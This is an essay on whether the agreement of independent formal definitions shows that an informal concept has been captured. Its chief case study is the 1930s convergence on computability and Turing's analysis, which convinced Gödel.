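# Convergence of independent formalizations as evidence that a concept has been captured

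## What it means for formal definitions to converge

When several people try to define an informal idea exactly and their definitions turn out to be equivalent, logicians and philosophers often take the agreement as a sign that the definitions are right. But if one of the equivalent definitions is wrong, they all are, so it is not obvious why a proof of their equivalence should count in favour of any of them.

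The best-known case of convergence is computability. In the 1930s several logicians tried to define exactly which functions a person could calculate by following fixed rules. Their definitions looked very different but picked out the same functions. Logicians call such agreement confluence. It became a standard argument for the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that every function computable by an effective method is computable by a Turing machine, an abstract device that reads and writes symbols on an unbounded tape according to a finite table of rules. Not everyone found the argument persuasive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* quotes the logician Georg Kreisel, who asked in 1965 "what excludes the case of a systematic error?", and Elliott Mendelson, who allowed in 1990 that all the definitions might describe a concept related to effective computability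 but not identical to it.

### Capture and explication

A formalization is an exact mathematical definition offered in place of an informal concept. It captures the concept when the two have the same extension, meaning that they apply to exactly the same things. Formalizations converge when they are separately motivated but turn out to be equivalent, exactly or within a stated tolerance. A mathematician can prove that two formalizations are equivalent, but capture is harder to prove because the concept is informal. One can write down axioms for the concept and derive capture from them, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one can still doubt whether the axioms are a satisfactory account of the concept.

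Capturing a concept also presupposes that it has a definite extension, but many informal concepts have vague boundaries. Rudolf Carnap set a less demanding goal for exact definitions, which he called explication. The task, he wrote in 1950, "consists in transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). According to *D. Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, he wanted the new concept to be exact, similar to the old one, fruitful in theory, and, once those requirements are met, simple. Similarity does not require the same extension. In Carnap's example, the everyday concept of a fish once included whales, but biologists found it useful to exclude them. Brun (2016) notes that Carnap also did not hold that every explication must use formal methods.

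Carnap held that a vague concept has no single correct exact replacement, or explication, only better and worse ones for a given purpose. An explication can therefore succeed without capturing anything. Peter Strawson objected that replacing the concept changes the subject and leaves the philosophical problem unsolved. Carnap replied that the problem often came from the vagueness of ordinary language. A follower of Carnap can still care about convergence, but can't treat it as proof of correctness. At most, it could suggest that quite different ways of making a concept exact give the same result, and that the result is probably useful.

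When formal definitions disagree, one of them may be mistaken, or the informal word may cover two concepts. Carnap's work on confirmation illustrates the second possibility. When scientists say that evidence E "confirms" a hypothesis H, they may mean that H is likely given E, so that P(H | E) exceeds some threshold, or that E has made H more likely than before, so that P(H | E) > P(H). Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and E lowers the probability of H from 0.9 to 0.85. E then confirms H by the threshold definition but counts against it by the comparative one. Both definitions are exact, and both are reasonable readings of the word. Carnap himself conflated them in parts of his first edition.

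### Why agreement could be evidence

Ordinary probability partly answers the opening puzzle for anyone who believes there is a definite concept to capture. Let A be the event that the definitions agree, and C the event that they all capture the concept. If C holds, the definitions share an extension and must agree, so P(A | C) = 1. Learning that they agree therefore multiplies the odds on C by 1 / P(A | not C), where the denominator is the chance that they would have agreed while missing the concept. If that chance is one in twenty, the odds rise twentyfold. If it is one in two, they double, and if a common error was nearly certain to produce agreement anyway, they hardly change. The equivalence of these particular definitions is a theorem and could not have been otherwise, but people aiming at one idea could have written down different definitions.

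Kreisel's question is about that bottom term, and independence is what keeps it small. Independence has three senses, which often come apart.

The weakest kind of independence is that different people did the work. Chen (2024), in *Confluence and Classification*, a dissertation on how mathematicians argue from convergence, notes that when Emil Post published his model of calculation in 1936, he already expected it to be equivalent to the existing definitions. Whether or not Post did so, an author who knows the accepted answer can discard any draft that doesn't match it, so the final draft's agreement with earlier definitions is weak evidence.

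Agreement between definitions is stronger evidence when they start from different ideas. Stephen Kleene, whose 1952 textbook made the fullest early case for the Church–Turing thesis, gave full weight to agreement between widely different notions. But *Varieties of confluence arguments, part 1* (Chen 2026) reports that he considered agreement among variants of a single notion "of less weight". Set theory offers a harder case. Gödel's constructible universe is a collection of sets that grows in stages, each adding the sets definable from what came before. Juliette Kennedy, Menachem Magidor and Jouko Väänänen proved that a range of apparently stronger languages of definition yield the same universe, and Kennedy took this as evidence for a thesis of the Church–Turing type. Penelope Maddy doubted that the languages were as conceptually distinct, or as independently motivated, as the definitions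 of computability. Chen sides with Maddy, and aptly likens the case to giving a Turing machine access to answers it could have computed itself, then being surprised that it computes nothing new.

The most demanding sense requires that the definitions share no assumption that would make them all wrong if it were false. Early work on recursion shows why this matters. Primitive recursion defines a function's value at n + 1 from its value at n. In 1935 Rózsa Péter proved that two schemes that look stronger, one using all the earlier values and one nesting the function inside itself, add no new functions. But in 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann had already described a function that can be calculated by rule and is not primitive recursive. The schemes agree with one another but fail to capture calculability, because they all recurse on a single variable while Ackermann's function recurses on two at once.

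### Grades of agreement

Definitions can also agree more or less closely, and a loose match is easier to reach by accident than a close one. Agreement is closest when the definitions have the same extension, meaning that they pick out exactly the same things. The definitions of computable function agree in this way, since a function satisfies one if and only if it satisfies the others.

Some formalizations assign a number instead of defining a set, and two of them may agree only up to an added constant. An example is algorithmic complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. If K₁ and K₂ measure it with different suitable programming languages, there is a constant c such that |K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c for every string x. Since c does not depend on x, the difference hardly matters for very long strings, but for strings shorter than c the bound is almost uninformative.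 Definitions built on such measures can still agree exactly. The essay *Randomness* recounts Leonid Levin's theorem that an infinite sequence is random exactly when a version of the complexity of its first n digits stays within some constant of n. Changing the language changes that constant but not which sequences are random.

Agreement up to a polynomial is looser. One model of computation may need n² steps for a task where another needs n⁴, but the task is solvable in polynomial time on both. Chen quotes Michael Sipser's textbook claim that "all reasonable deterministic computational models are polynomially equivalent". The claim holds only if "reasonable" excludes codings (ways of writing the input down for a machine) that are rigged to contain the answer. Udi Boker and Nachum Dershowitz consider the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every node once, for which nobody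 knows a fast general method. If the coding lists the nodes in the order of such a route whenever one exists, a single pass along the list shows whether there is one.

Sometimes two formalizations agree only on a restricted domain. Mathematicians who study the long-run behaviour of systems have two natural ways to arrange all measure-preserving transformations, which move points without changing the size of regions, into one space. Eli Glasner and Jonathan King, and separately Daniel Rudolph, proved that the same properties are typical in both spaces, provided the properties meet certain regularity conditions. This leaves open whether the spaces agree on other properties. The logician Matthew Foreman tried to extend the result to all such spaces, and found that a stricter standard of equivalence has easy counterexamples.

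A stranger instance concerns the continuum hypothesis in set theory, the claim that no infinite set has a size strictly between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. Hugh Woodin proved, under strong assumptions, that there are axioms that each give a complete theory of a certain part of the universe of sets, by the standards of a logic he devised. These theories differ, but the hypothesis is false in all of them. According to Chen, however, an entirely analogous argument supports the hypothesis, so the theories' agreement on the one point people care about is less impressive than it looks.

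In the loosest grade of convergence, two definitions have the same formula but are not equivalent. Richard Feynman remarked that the equations for many different physical situations look exactly the same once one changes the letters, so a physicist who has solved one set of equations has also solved the other. But the letters stand for different quantities, and Maddy, discussing this passage, resists inferring that nature has some underlying unity. Two definitions with the same formula may likewise be about different things.

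### What people conclude from convergence

According to Chen, an appeal to convergence presents equivalences between definitions as evidence for something, but what they are meant to support varies. The 2024 dissertation distinguishes six possibilities. The 2026 paper discusses the three practical ones and leaves the other three (correctness, fruitfulness and robustness) to a planned second part.

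The best-known conclusion drawn from convergence is that the formal definitions have captured the intuitive concept. *Randomness* draws this conclusion explicitly, taking the agreement of several formalizations of random sequence as evidence that the intuitive notion coincides with Per Martin-Löf's. Chen calls this use of convergence "joint-carving" and thinks it needs outside support, some reason to single out one definition as right. For computability, Turing supplied that support with a direct analysis, an argument from the informal concept to one formal definition.

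Working mathematicians more often want a justification for being informal. They describe a procedure in words and trust that somebody could turn the description into a formal program. Chen's neatest evidence that this "rigor assurance" is separate from capture comes from a theory that extends computation to infinitely many steps. Noam Greenberg writes of applying "some kind of Church-Turing thesis" in that theory, although Chen observes that there was no conspicuous informal notion of transfinite calculation to capture.

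Even when formal definitions converge, results can depend on coding. One example comes from extending a theory by adding the statement that it is consistent, then repeating this past every finite stage. Turing showed that for any true sentence of the form "every number passes this mechanical check", there is a way of coding the infinite stages under which one of the resulting theories proves the sentence. The answer is built into the choice of code. In a textbook on classification problems, Su Gao invokes the Church–Turing thesis early on to justify using informal algorithms, and observes near the end that rival codings of the same structures have always turned out equivalent in practice. I would not expect one book to need both remarks if they made the same point, and Chen takes the contrast as decisive.

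Convergence can also suggest that a subject is worth pursuing, even if no one had a concept in mind beforehand. Weakly compact cardinals, a kind of very large infinite number, did not come from an everyday idea, but they have many equivalent definitions, which arose separately as mathematicians extended facts about finite collections to infinite ones. Akihiro Kanamori and Magidor called the equivalences good evidence for the "naturalness and efficacy of the concept".

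The two remaining uses are to guess that the next definition will agree too, which Chen concedes is mostly ordinary induction, and to argue that a concept is robust because attempts to enlarge it fail. Chen's primary example of robustness is Péter's result, but Ackermann's function shows that this kind of robustness is little evidence of capture. Kleene's version of the argument is better. He reported that every method for constructing a calculable function outside the accepted class produced either a function inside it or one that nobody could calculate by rule. Deciding that nobody could calculate a function by rule requires a judgement about the informal concept, so his argument does bear on capture. Chen describes the six uses as largely orthogonal, but here they overlap more than that.

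They also need very different amounts of support. A proof that two codings are equivalent is all the evidence anyone needs that results carry over between those two. For capture, the same proof leaves the chance of a common error untouched. Anyone weighing a claim of capture has these questions to ask:

1. Who converged, and what did they know of one another's work?
2. How independent were their starting ideas, and do the definitions have a shared assumption?
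3. On what did they converge: a set of things, a number, a ranking, or only the look of an equation?
4. How exactly do they agree, and over what domain?
5. Which rivals are left over? Christopher Porter, whose work on randomness Chen discusses, holds that equivalence supports capture only where there is a single group of equivalent definitions, with no serious competitor outside it.
6. Does a direct analysis exist that leads from the informal concept to one of the definitions without relying on the agreement?

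## Computable functions: the agreement of the 1930s

We can show that a problem has a mechanical method of solution by producing the method. Showing that it has none is harder, because the proof has to cover every possible method and so needs an exact definition of what counts as one. Church (1936), in *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, proposed an exact definition to replace the informal concept of effective calculability, then described a problem that no method fitting the definition could solve. A function is effectively calculable if a person with pencil, paper and unlimited time could work out its values by following exact instructions, without any ingenuity. By the end of 1936 logicians had defined the concept in terms of formulas, equations and machines.

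### Doubling a number in three ways

The oldest of the definitions grew out of a notation for functions. Alonzo Church, a logician at Princeton, wrote λx[P] for the function whose value at x is P, so that λx[x + 3] is the function that adds three. To apply it to an argument, one replaces x by that argument throughout P, a step called reduction. Church's basic formulas contain nothing but variables, λ and brackets, so he had to make the numbers out of functions too. His numeral for n is a function that applies another function n times: 1 is λfx.f(x), 2 is λfx.f(f(x)), and so on, where λfx introduces two arguments in turn. A function on the positive integers is λ-definable if there is a formula that, applied to the numeral for any n, reduces to the numeral for the function's value at n. For doubling one can use

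λnfx.n(f, n(f, x)),

which applies f n times and then n times more. With 2 in place of n, the inner part becomes f(f(x)) and the outer part adds two further applications. The result is λfx.f(f(f(f(x)))), the numeral for 4.

General recursiveness began with a suggestion that Jacques Herbrand made to Kurt Gödel in a letter of 1931, and that Gödel reworked in lectures at Princeton in 1934. A function is general recursive if there is a finite set of equations from which exactly one value follows for each argument. Only two rules are available: put a numeral for a variable, and replace equals by equals. If S(x) is the number after x, two equations are enough for doubling:

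d(1) = S(1)
d(S(x)) = S(S(d(x)))

To double 2, we substitute 1 for x in the second equation, which gives d(S(1)) = S(S(d(1))). We then use the first equation to replace d(1) with S(1), so d(S(1)) = S(S(S(1))), which is 4.

Alan Turing's machine has a finite number of internal states and reads one square of its tape at a time. Its current state and the symbol on that square determine what it prints, where it moves and which state it enters next. A function is Turing-computable if some machine, started with any argument on its tape, eventually stops with the function's value on the tape. A machine with one working state can double a binary number. It moves right on a 0 or a 1, and on a blank it prints 0 and stops, which turns 10 (2) into 100 (4). If numbers are written as rows of strokes instead, a doubling machine has to move back and forth, copying one stroke at a time.

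### Why the three agree

The normal form theorem is the clearest route to the equivalence. Kleene described its discovery in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory* (1981). He published a first version of the theorem in 1936 and what he considered the best one in 1943.

The first step is to turn computations into numbers. Church, adapting a device of Gödel's, gave λ the number 1, opening brackets 11, closing brackets 13, and the variables a, b, c the primes 17, 19, 23. A formula becomes the product of successive primes raised to the numbers of its symbols, so λa[a] becomes 2¹ · 3¹⁷ · 5¹¹ · 7¹⁷ · 11¹³. Anyone who factors the number can recover the formula. The same method encodes a list of formulas, and hence an entire computation, as a single number.

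Next comes a check. Suppose e is the code of a set of equations, x is an argument and y is any number at all. Does y code a complete computation of the value that e gives for x? To find out, one compares each line with the earlier ones, and the length of the job is known in advance. Primitive recursion, the simple recursion on one variable described earlier, is enough for this. Kleene wrote T(e, x, y) for "yes, it does" and U(y) for the answer at the end of the computation. The last ingredient is a search through y = 0, 1, 2 and so on until T holds. If μy means "the least y such that", every general recursive function φ has the form

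φ(x) = U(μy T(e, x, y)).

Only the search has no limit fixed beforehand. Kleene observed that the method applies as directly to λ-formulas and Turing machines, each with its own version of T. Conversely, all three formalisms can carry out primitive recursions and open-ended searches, so each can evaluate the normal forms of the other two and therefore define every function they define.

The proof also shows that definitions can agree while having little in common. If each single step of a definition is simple enough for a primitive recursive check, the definition yields only functions in the class, and if it also allows primitive recursion and search, it yields all of them. Later definitions that met both conditions were bound to agree, so a long list of them is weaker evidence than its length suggests.

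### How independent were the authors?

Church taught his λ-notation in a 1931–32 course, as part of a new system of logic. Kleene, then his student, wrote a thesis on arithmetic in that system. In the spring of 1934, Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser showed that the system was inconsistent, so it proved every sentence. The inconsistency did not extend to the λ-calculus, and by then the logicians at Princeton had been discussing λ-definability for months.

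*Step by Recursive Step* (Sieg 1997) dates Church's first formulation of his thesis, in terms of λ-definability, to February or March 1934. Gödel, who had come to the Institute for Advanced Study the previous autumn, thought the proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church offered to prove that λ-definability included any definition Gödel could propose that seemed even partially satisfactory. Gödel's lectures that spring contained the recursion equations, though he didn't present them as the definition Church had asked for. In a letter of 1965 he recalled being "not at all convinced" at the time that they covered all possible recursions. Church and Kleene proved that the two notions were equivalent, and when Church made his thesis public in April 1935, he stated it in terms of Gödel's notion instead of his own.

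Turing heard about the Princeton work just as he was ready to send off his 1936 paper. He added an appendix outlining a proof that his definition was equivalent to λ-definability, and gave the details in 1937. Emil Post's short 1936 note contains the same idea as Turing's machine. Kleene called the note independent of Turing's work but not of the work at Princeton.

The four definitions were not four separate discoveries, because some of the same people worked on more than one. Church credited Kleene with a share in λ-definability, with the main changes to Gödel's definition of recursiveness, and with most of the proof that the two agree. Only Turing arrived at his definition before he knew of the ones it would have to match.

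The record is much better if we count starting ideas. Church introduced λ to make the notation for functions clear, and Kleene recalled that nobody guessed it could define all the calculable functions, so nobody could have shaped it to fit them. Gödel had just rejected λ-definability and had no obvious reason to devise equations that would reproduce it. Although the Princeton logicians talked constantly, there is little sign that they adjusted one definition to fit the other.

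### Agreement, and a run of successes

Church put the confluence argument in a footnote. He wrote that the equivalence of two widely different and, in his opinion, equally natural definitions "adds to the strength of the reasons adduced below", which were his main case. He concluded only that the definitions are as general as the intuitive notion allows, and his worry was that they might be too narrow. Kleene, writing in 1952 when Turing's definition and others were also available, made a stronger claim. Chen quotes him as calling the agreement of several very different notions "a strong indication that this class is fundamental". Kleene offered this as evidence for Church's thesis, but a class of functions can be fundamental without being the one people had in mind.

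Post objected to Church's calling his proposal a definition, because he considered it a working hypothesis. He wrote that presenting it as a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification".

Some verification had begun before there was a second definition to compare. In early 1932 Kleene needed a λ-formula for the predecessor function, which takes each number to the one before it and leaves 1 where it is. The difficulty is that Church's numerals only repeat things. A numeral can easily apply a function once more, but it has no obvious way of applying it once less. Sitting in a dentist's office, Kleene saw that he could work with triples of numbers and repeat the operation

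(a, b, c) → (b, c, c + 1).

Repeatedly replacing (a, b, c) with (b, c, c + 1), starting from (1, 1, 1), produces (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4), (3, 4, 5) and so on. The first entries of these triples, 1, 1, 2, 3, are the predecessors of 1, 2, 3, 4. When Kleene brought the result to Church, Church said he had just about convinced himself that no formula for the predecessor function existed.

Kleene went on to show that the various forms of recursion and the search for a least number were also λ-definable. In an interview that Chen quotes, he said that "everything you thought of that you wanted to prove λ-definable, you could". These successes form an inductive argument from people's informal judgements about which functions they can calculate, so the argument has force even if there is only one definition. The predecessor function was a good test because the person who knew the calculus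 best had expected it not to be λ-definable. But all the examples came from a few people in one tradition, and an earlier class of functions could have had a similar run of successes.

### A natural class that fell short

That class was the primitive recursive functions, which include all the familiar functions of arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* traces them to Richard Dedekind, who defined addition, multiplication and exponentiation by recursion, and to Thoralf Skolem, whose 1923 paper was the first devoted entirely to recursive definability. In 1931 Gödel called them simply "recursive".

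Ackermann's function lies outside. In a simplified form that Péter and Raphael Robinson later gave it, the equations are

A(0, n) = n + 1
A(m + 1, 0) = A(m, 1)
A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n)).

Every use of the last two equations either lowers the first argument or keeps it and lowers the second, so the calculation always ends. The values grow very quickly as m rises. A(1, n) is n + 2, A(2, n) is 2n + 3, and A(3, n) is 2ⁿ⁺³ − 3, while A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits. For any primitive recursive function f, there is an m such that f(n) < A(m, n) for every n. If A(n, n) were primitive recursive, there would be some m with A(n, n) < A(m, n) for every n, and putting n = m would give A(m, m) < A(m, m), which is impossible. But the three equations are a valid definition in the style of Herbrand and Gödel, so the larger class includes the function.

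When Church proposed his thesis, Kleene tried to refute it by constructing a calculable function outside the larger class of λ-definable functions. He used a method that works for the primitive recursive functions without Ackermann's equations. If we list all the definitions of primitive recursive functions of one variable, and let g(n) be one more than the value of the nth function at n, then anyone can calculate g, but it differs from every function on the list. Kleene soon realised that he couldn't do this effectively for the λ-definable functions, and "became overnight a supporter of the thesis". The construction needs a list of only those formulas that give a value for every argument, and no mechanical rule can produce one. If the list includes other formulas as well, the nth may have no value at n, which would leave g(n) undefined.

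Kleene's failure to diagonalize out of the class of 1936 is better evidence than another example of a calculable function inside it would have been. Diagonalization produces a calculable function outside the primitive recursive functions, and outside any other class of everywhere-defined functions that can be listed by rule, but it doesn't work on the class of 1936. A calculable function might still lie outside that class for some other reason.

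### Numbers and the strings that stand for them

The three definitions agree about functions on numbers, but a Turing machine works on strings and the λ-calculus on formulas, so each needs a way to represent numbers. An odd choice of representation can make an uncomputable function look computable. Let H be a set of numbers for which no Turing machine can decide membership, such as the codes of machines that eventually stop when started on a blank tape. Suppose we write each number n as n strokes followed by the letter a if n is in H and by b if it isn't. A machine can then "decide" membership in H by reading the last letter, because the notation already contains the answer.

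Nobody could count in this notation, because writing the next number would require knowing whether it belonged to H. Stewart Shapiro argued in 1982 that an acceptable notation has to make the successor function computable. This condition solves the problem, because a machine that can count in a notation can translate n strokes into it by counting up from the first numeral, and translate back by counting until it finds a match. It can therefore convert, compute and convert back, so all such notations give the same computable functions. Michael Rescorla objected in 2007 that this condition uses computability to explain computability. His objection counts against the thesis as an analysis of what calculating with numbers is, but less against the claim about extension, since one can state Shapiro's condition for Turing machines on strings, without using the informal concept.

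The same difficulty affects comparisons between whole models of computation. Boker and Dershowitz (2022), in *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?*, note that the logicians of the 1930s relied on "natural mappings" between numbers, strings and formulas, and that the choice of mapping can affect which model looks stronger. They report that mappings that preserve the objects' structure remove this effect.

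Even with sensible codings, two models can each simulate the other without being equivalent. Jay and Vergara (2014), in *Confusion in the Church-Turing Thesis*, also require that a model be able to compute, on its own objects, the effect of translating them into the other model and back. The λ-calculus fails this test when its objects are its own formulas, because no λ-formula can decide whether two fully reduced formulas without free variables are the same. A Turing machine can decide this by comparing their symbols, but a λ-formula can't inspect how another formula is written. It can only apply the formula and use the result. In combinatory logic, a relative of the λ-calculus without variables, the expressions SKK and SKS are written differently but both return whatever they receive, so no combination of S and K can tell them apart.

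The equivalence that Church and Kleene proved still holds exactly for functions of positive integers, for which Church stated his theorems. According to Jay and Vergara, the confusion began when Kleene omitted this restriction from his 1952 statement of the thesis. People who cite the agreement as if it covered computation on every kind of object claim more than anyone proved in 1936.

### The steps themselves

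The failure of primitive recursion is a precedent for the systematic error that Kreisel worried about. Mendelson's milder doubt was that the definitions might describe a neighbouring concept. For example, all three ignore limits on time and paper, so they count Ackermann's function as calculable although nobody could ever write out A(4, 3) in full. Someone who thinks a function is calculable only if people can compute its values in practice would reject all three definitions, and their equivalence would not answer the objection. Even so, Boker and Dershowitz report that Mendelson regarded Turing's argument as a proof of the thesis.

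Church's definition of a recursive function requires a value for each argument, but not a constructive proof that the calculation will ever reach it. He conceded that a reader who insists on such a proof may object to calling the procedure effective, and added that the same is true of λ-definable functions. Because both definitions are open to this objection, their agreement doesn't settle whether the class is too wide.

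A more serious shared assumption appears in Church's main argument for his thesis. He described an algorithm as producing a series of expressions, each effectively calculable from the ones before, until the person calculating can tell that it has finished and read off the answer. Once the expressions have code numbers, the algorithm can be described by two functions, one that gives the next expression and one that extracts the final value. If both are recursive, so is the function that the algorithm calculates. But the definition of an algorithm requires only that the two functions be effectively calculable, and the dispute is over whether every such function is recursive. Church proposed to interpret the requirement as recursiveness, and said that without some such interpretation it was hard to see how to give the notion of an algorithm an exact meaning.

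His other argument concerns functions whose values are provable in a system of logic, and it treats the system's rules in the same way. Church acknowledged that Gödel had proposed substantially the same conditions in his 1934 lectures, using primitive recursion, so the two men were hardly independent on this point.

Wilfried Sieg called the move the "stumbling block" in Church's argument and the reasoning semi-circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers that too harsh, because Church never appealed to his thesis to justify the step, but merely gave it too little support. This seems a fair verdict on Church's logic, but it doesn't help the confluence argument. Reducing a λ-formula, substituting in an equation and moving along a tape are all recursive steps, and the proof of equivalence depends on their simplicity. If people could carry out a non-recursive step by rule, the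 three definitions would all miss it and still agree with one another. To exclude that possibility, somebody had to start with the person doing the calculation, as Turing did, and argue that every step that person can take by rule breaks down into simple ones.

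## Why Turing's analysis convinced Gödel

By 1935 Church could show that two different definitions of effective calculability were equivalent, one of which came from Gödel's own lectures. There is no sign that this persuaded Gödel that either was right. He did not accept that they captured the concept until after Turing's paper appeared, and he credited Turing for decades. He is a useful test case for arguments from convergence because he knew the definitions as well as anyone, and something other than their agreement changed his mind.

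### Gödel's verdicts by date

When Gödel told Church in early 1934 that λ-definability was "thoroughly unsatisfactory" as a definition, he had no alternative to offer. Church wrote to Kleene in November 1935 that Gödel's only idea at the time had been to leave effective calculability undefined, state its generally accepted properties as axioms, and work from those. In his lectures in spring 1934, Gödel remarked that every function that a finite procedure can calculate seemed to be recursive, if one allowed general enough kinds of recursion. He called this a heuristic principle and said it couldn't be proved because finite computation had not been defined.

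In 1936 Gödel considered a series of formal systems S₁, S₂ and so on, each of a higher order than the last. What one can prove depends on which system one uses, but he observed that a function computable in any of the systems is already computable in S₁. He concluded that computability is "in a certain sense 'absolute'" (quoted in Kennedy 2012, *On Formalism Freeness*), but he did not go on to claim that anyone had captured the informal idea.

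Gödel was much less guarded about Turing. In undated notes from the 1930s he wrote that Turing had established the correct definition of mechanical computability "beyond any doubt", and in 1951 he called the analysis "most satisfactory", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records. Church, reviewing Turing's paper in 1937, also conceded that its definition had an advantage over his own, since it made the identification with the ordinary notion "evident immediately".

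Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 showed that a certain formal system, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute some sentences of arithmetic. The proof clearly covered similar systems, but to state the theorem for all formal systems, he had to say what a formal system is. By 1963 he thought Turing had settled that a formal system is any mechanical procedure for producing formulas. Gödel needed a definition of "mechanical" he could trust because, if it had left some procedures out, one of them might have produced a complete system, and the general theorem would have been false.

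### A clerk with squared paper

In 1936 a "computer" was a person whose job was calculation, and Turing's argument is about such a person. He began by admitting that any argument for his claim must finally appeal to intuition. He then offered three kinds of argument: a direct appeal to intuition, a proof that his definition was equivalent to another, and examples of numbers that his machines could compute. He wrote that an equivalence proof helps if the new definition has the greater intuitive appeal.

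Turing's direct appeal to intuition starts with a clerk writing on paper ruled into squares. Turing replaces the paper with a tape one square wide, then argues for several limits on what the clerk can do.

1. The clerk uses finitely many symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would differ so slightly that nobody could tell them apart.
2. The clerk takes in at most some fixed number B of squares at a glance. Turing's example was a pair of numerals made of fifteen and sixteen nines. To find out whether they are the same, one has to go through them figure by figure.
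3. The clerk has finitely many relevant states of mind, for the same reason that there are finitely many symbols. Anyone who needs to keep track of more can write it down.
4. In one step the clerk changes at most one symbol, on a square under observation, and shifts attention by at most some fixed distance L.
5. The symbols under observation and the state of mind together determine what the clerk does next.

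Given these limits, we can write the clerk's behaviour as a table. With k symbols, B squares in view and n states of mind, the clerk can be in at most n · kᴮ situations. For ten symbols, five squares and fifty states of mind, the table needs at most 50 × 10⁵, or five million, rows, each listing what to write, where to look and which state to enter. A machine that reads B squares at once can follow the table, with one internal state for each of the clerk's states of mind.

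An ordinary Turing machine reads only one square at a time, so it needs several steps to reproduce one of the clerk's. It moves across the B squares and records their symbols in its internal state. There are only kᴮ possible records, so a finite number of states is enough. The machine then follows the matching row of the table, goes back to change the required square, and moves on by at most L squares. The result on the tape is the same as the clerk's.

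### How the circularity disappears

Church had described a calculation as a series of steps, and had to interpret "effective" steps as recursive ones. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays, who analysed calculation in the 1930s as derivation in a formal system, had to require something similar of their rules. Turing's second and third limits make this requirement unnecessary. A function with only finitely many arguments is always recursive, because a table can list its values. The clerk's next move depends on which of five million situations holds, so a machine can follow the table whatever its entries are and however anybody thought of them. To take a non-recursive step by rule, the clerk would have to respond appropriately to infinitely many situations, which the limits on perception and memory exclude.

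All three definitions assume that each step is simple, but Turing derives this from premises about people. Someone who knows nothing about recursive functions can judge whether those premises are true.

The limits are still premises, and Robin Gandy, who had been Turing's student, complained about how quickly Turing moved from paper to tape. Turing said only that he thought readers would agree that the second dimension was not essential. But squares next to each other on a page may be far apart on a tape. Suppose we copy a page onto a tape by writing each symbol with its row and column. A clerk looking at row 3, column 5 can glance up at row 2, but the machine has to search the tape for the entry marked (2, 5), comparing figures. The machine eventually finds the entry, so using a page doesn't make any more functions computable. But the fourth limit, which was plausible for the clerk's eyes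 on the page, no longer holds for single steps on the tape. A careful proof would state the limits for the page and then show that a tape machine gets the same results.

Gödel attacked the third limit in a note published in the 1970s, accusing Turing of a philosophical error in arguing that mental procedures cannot go beyond mechanical ones. Gödel wrote that the mind is "not static, but constantly developing". It may have finitely many distinguishable states at each moment, but in his view their number could grow without limit as people come to understand more abstract concepts. He mentioned the search for new axioms in set theory as a possible example.

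This isn't a retraction, though it looks like one. Turing's clerk follows instructions fixed in advance, which by definition call for no insight, whereas a mathematician who finds a new axiom is not following such instructions. Gödel had said in 1964 that the existence of finite but non-mechanical procedures has no bearing on whether Turing defined mechanical procedure correctly. The charge also seems unfair to Turing. Sieg points out in *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)* that Turing accepted that going beyond a particular formal theory takes non-mechanical steps of intuition. Turing also gave a version of his argument without states of mind. A clerk can always stop work, leave a note explaining how to go on, and come back later, so the note can replace the state of mind.

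Turing's clerk works on symbols, so choosing a notation for numbers may still introduce circularity. In *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, Rescorla raises this circularity as an objection to analyses based on Turing's work, but still endorses Church's thesis.

### The 1946 lecture

In a 1946 lecture at Princeton's bicentennial, Gödel seemed to give a different reason for admiring the definition. He said that general recursiveness "(or Turing computability)" was important largely because its definition is absolute, meaning that it doesn't depend on the formalism chosen. He added that "by a kind of miracle it is not necessary to distinguish orders", and that diagonalization does not lead outside the class. If computability is the right notion because every formalism gives the same result, then this is the argument from convergence that had not persuaded him eleven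 years earlier.

In 1965, Gödel sharpened the claim to say that every formal system that includes arithmetic can compute exactly the functions that arithmetic can compute by itself. The argument for this helps explain why the formalisms agree. Suppose a consistent system S proves the correct equation f(n) = m for each n. To calculate f(n), we go through the proofs of S one by one until one ends in an equation of this form. If a machine can check proofs in S, this search is recursive, so f is recursive and arithmetic can already compute it.

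Computability is absolute only if we restrict ourselves to formal systems. Suppose a system has a rule that lets us infer "every number has property P" from the infinitely many premises P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on. Added to ordinary arithmetic, this rule makes every true sentence of arithmetic provable, including every truth about whether a given Turing machine eventually stops. A function that no Turing machine can compute is therefore computable in this system. The system isn't formal, because nobody can apply a rule with infinitely many premises. But to exclude it for that reason we need to know what a formal system is, and Gödel thought that Turing had given the definition.

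Kennedy treats Turing's analysis as what convinced Gödel, and the absoluteness he praised as something he could build on afterwards. She calls a direct analysis that plays this role "grounding." The passage in the lecture mentions Turing only in a parenthesis, so her reading relies on Gödel's other statements, but those are consistent and some predate 1946. Her reading also explains how one definition can support another. If Turing's definition captures calculability and Church's is equivalent to Turing's, then Church's must capture calculability too. The equivalence proof then only has to extend a conclusion reached on other grounds, rather than make a shared error look unlikely.

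### Two notions without a Turing

Gödel hoped that provability and definability, like computability, could be defined without depending on a particular formalism, though neither looked promising. We can extend any formal system we trust with equally evident axioms, such as a statement of its consistency, and keep doing so into the transfinite, so no single formalism contains them all. Gödel suggested that absolute provability might instead come from axioms about how large the universe of sets is, and that these might decide every question in set theory. In 1967, Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay showed that the usual axioms of this kind leave the continuum hypothesis undecided.

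For definability, the obstacle is a paradox about ordinals, which extend the counting numbers beyond the finite ones. A language has only countably many definitions, so there is a least ordinal that can't be defined in it. But that description seems to define it. We can avoid the paradox by saying that no language can express its own notion of definability, but then every language has a richer one above it.

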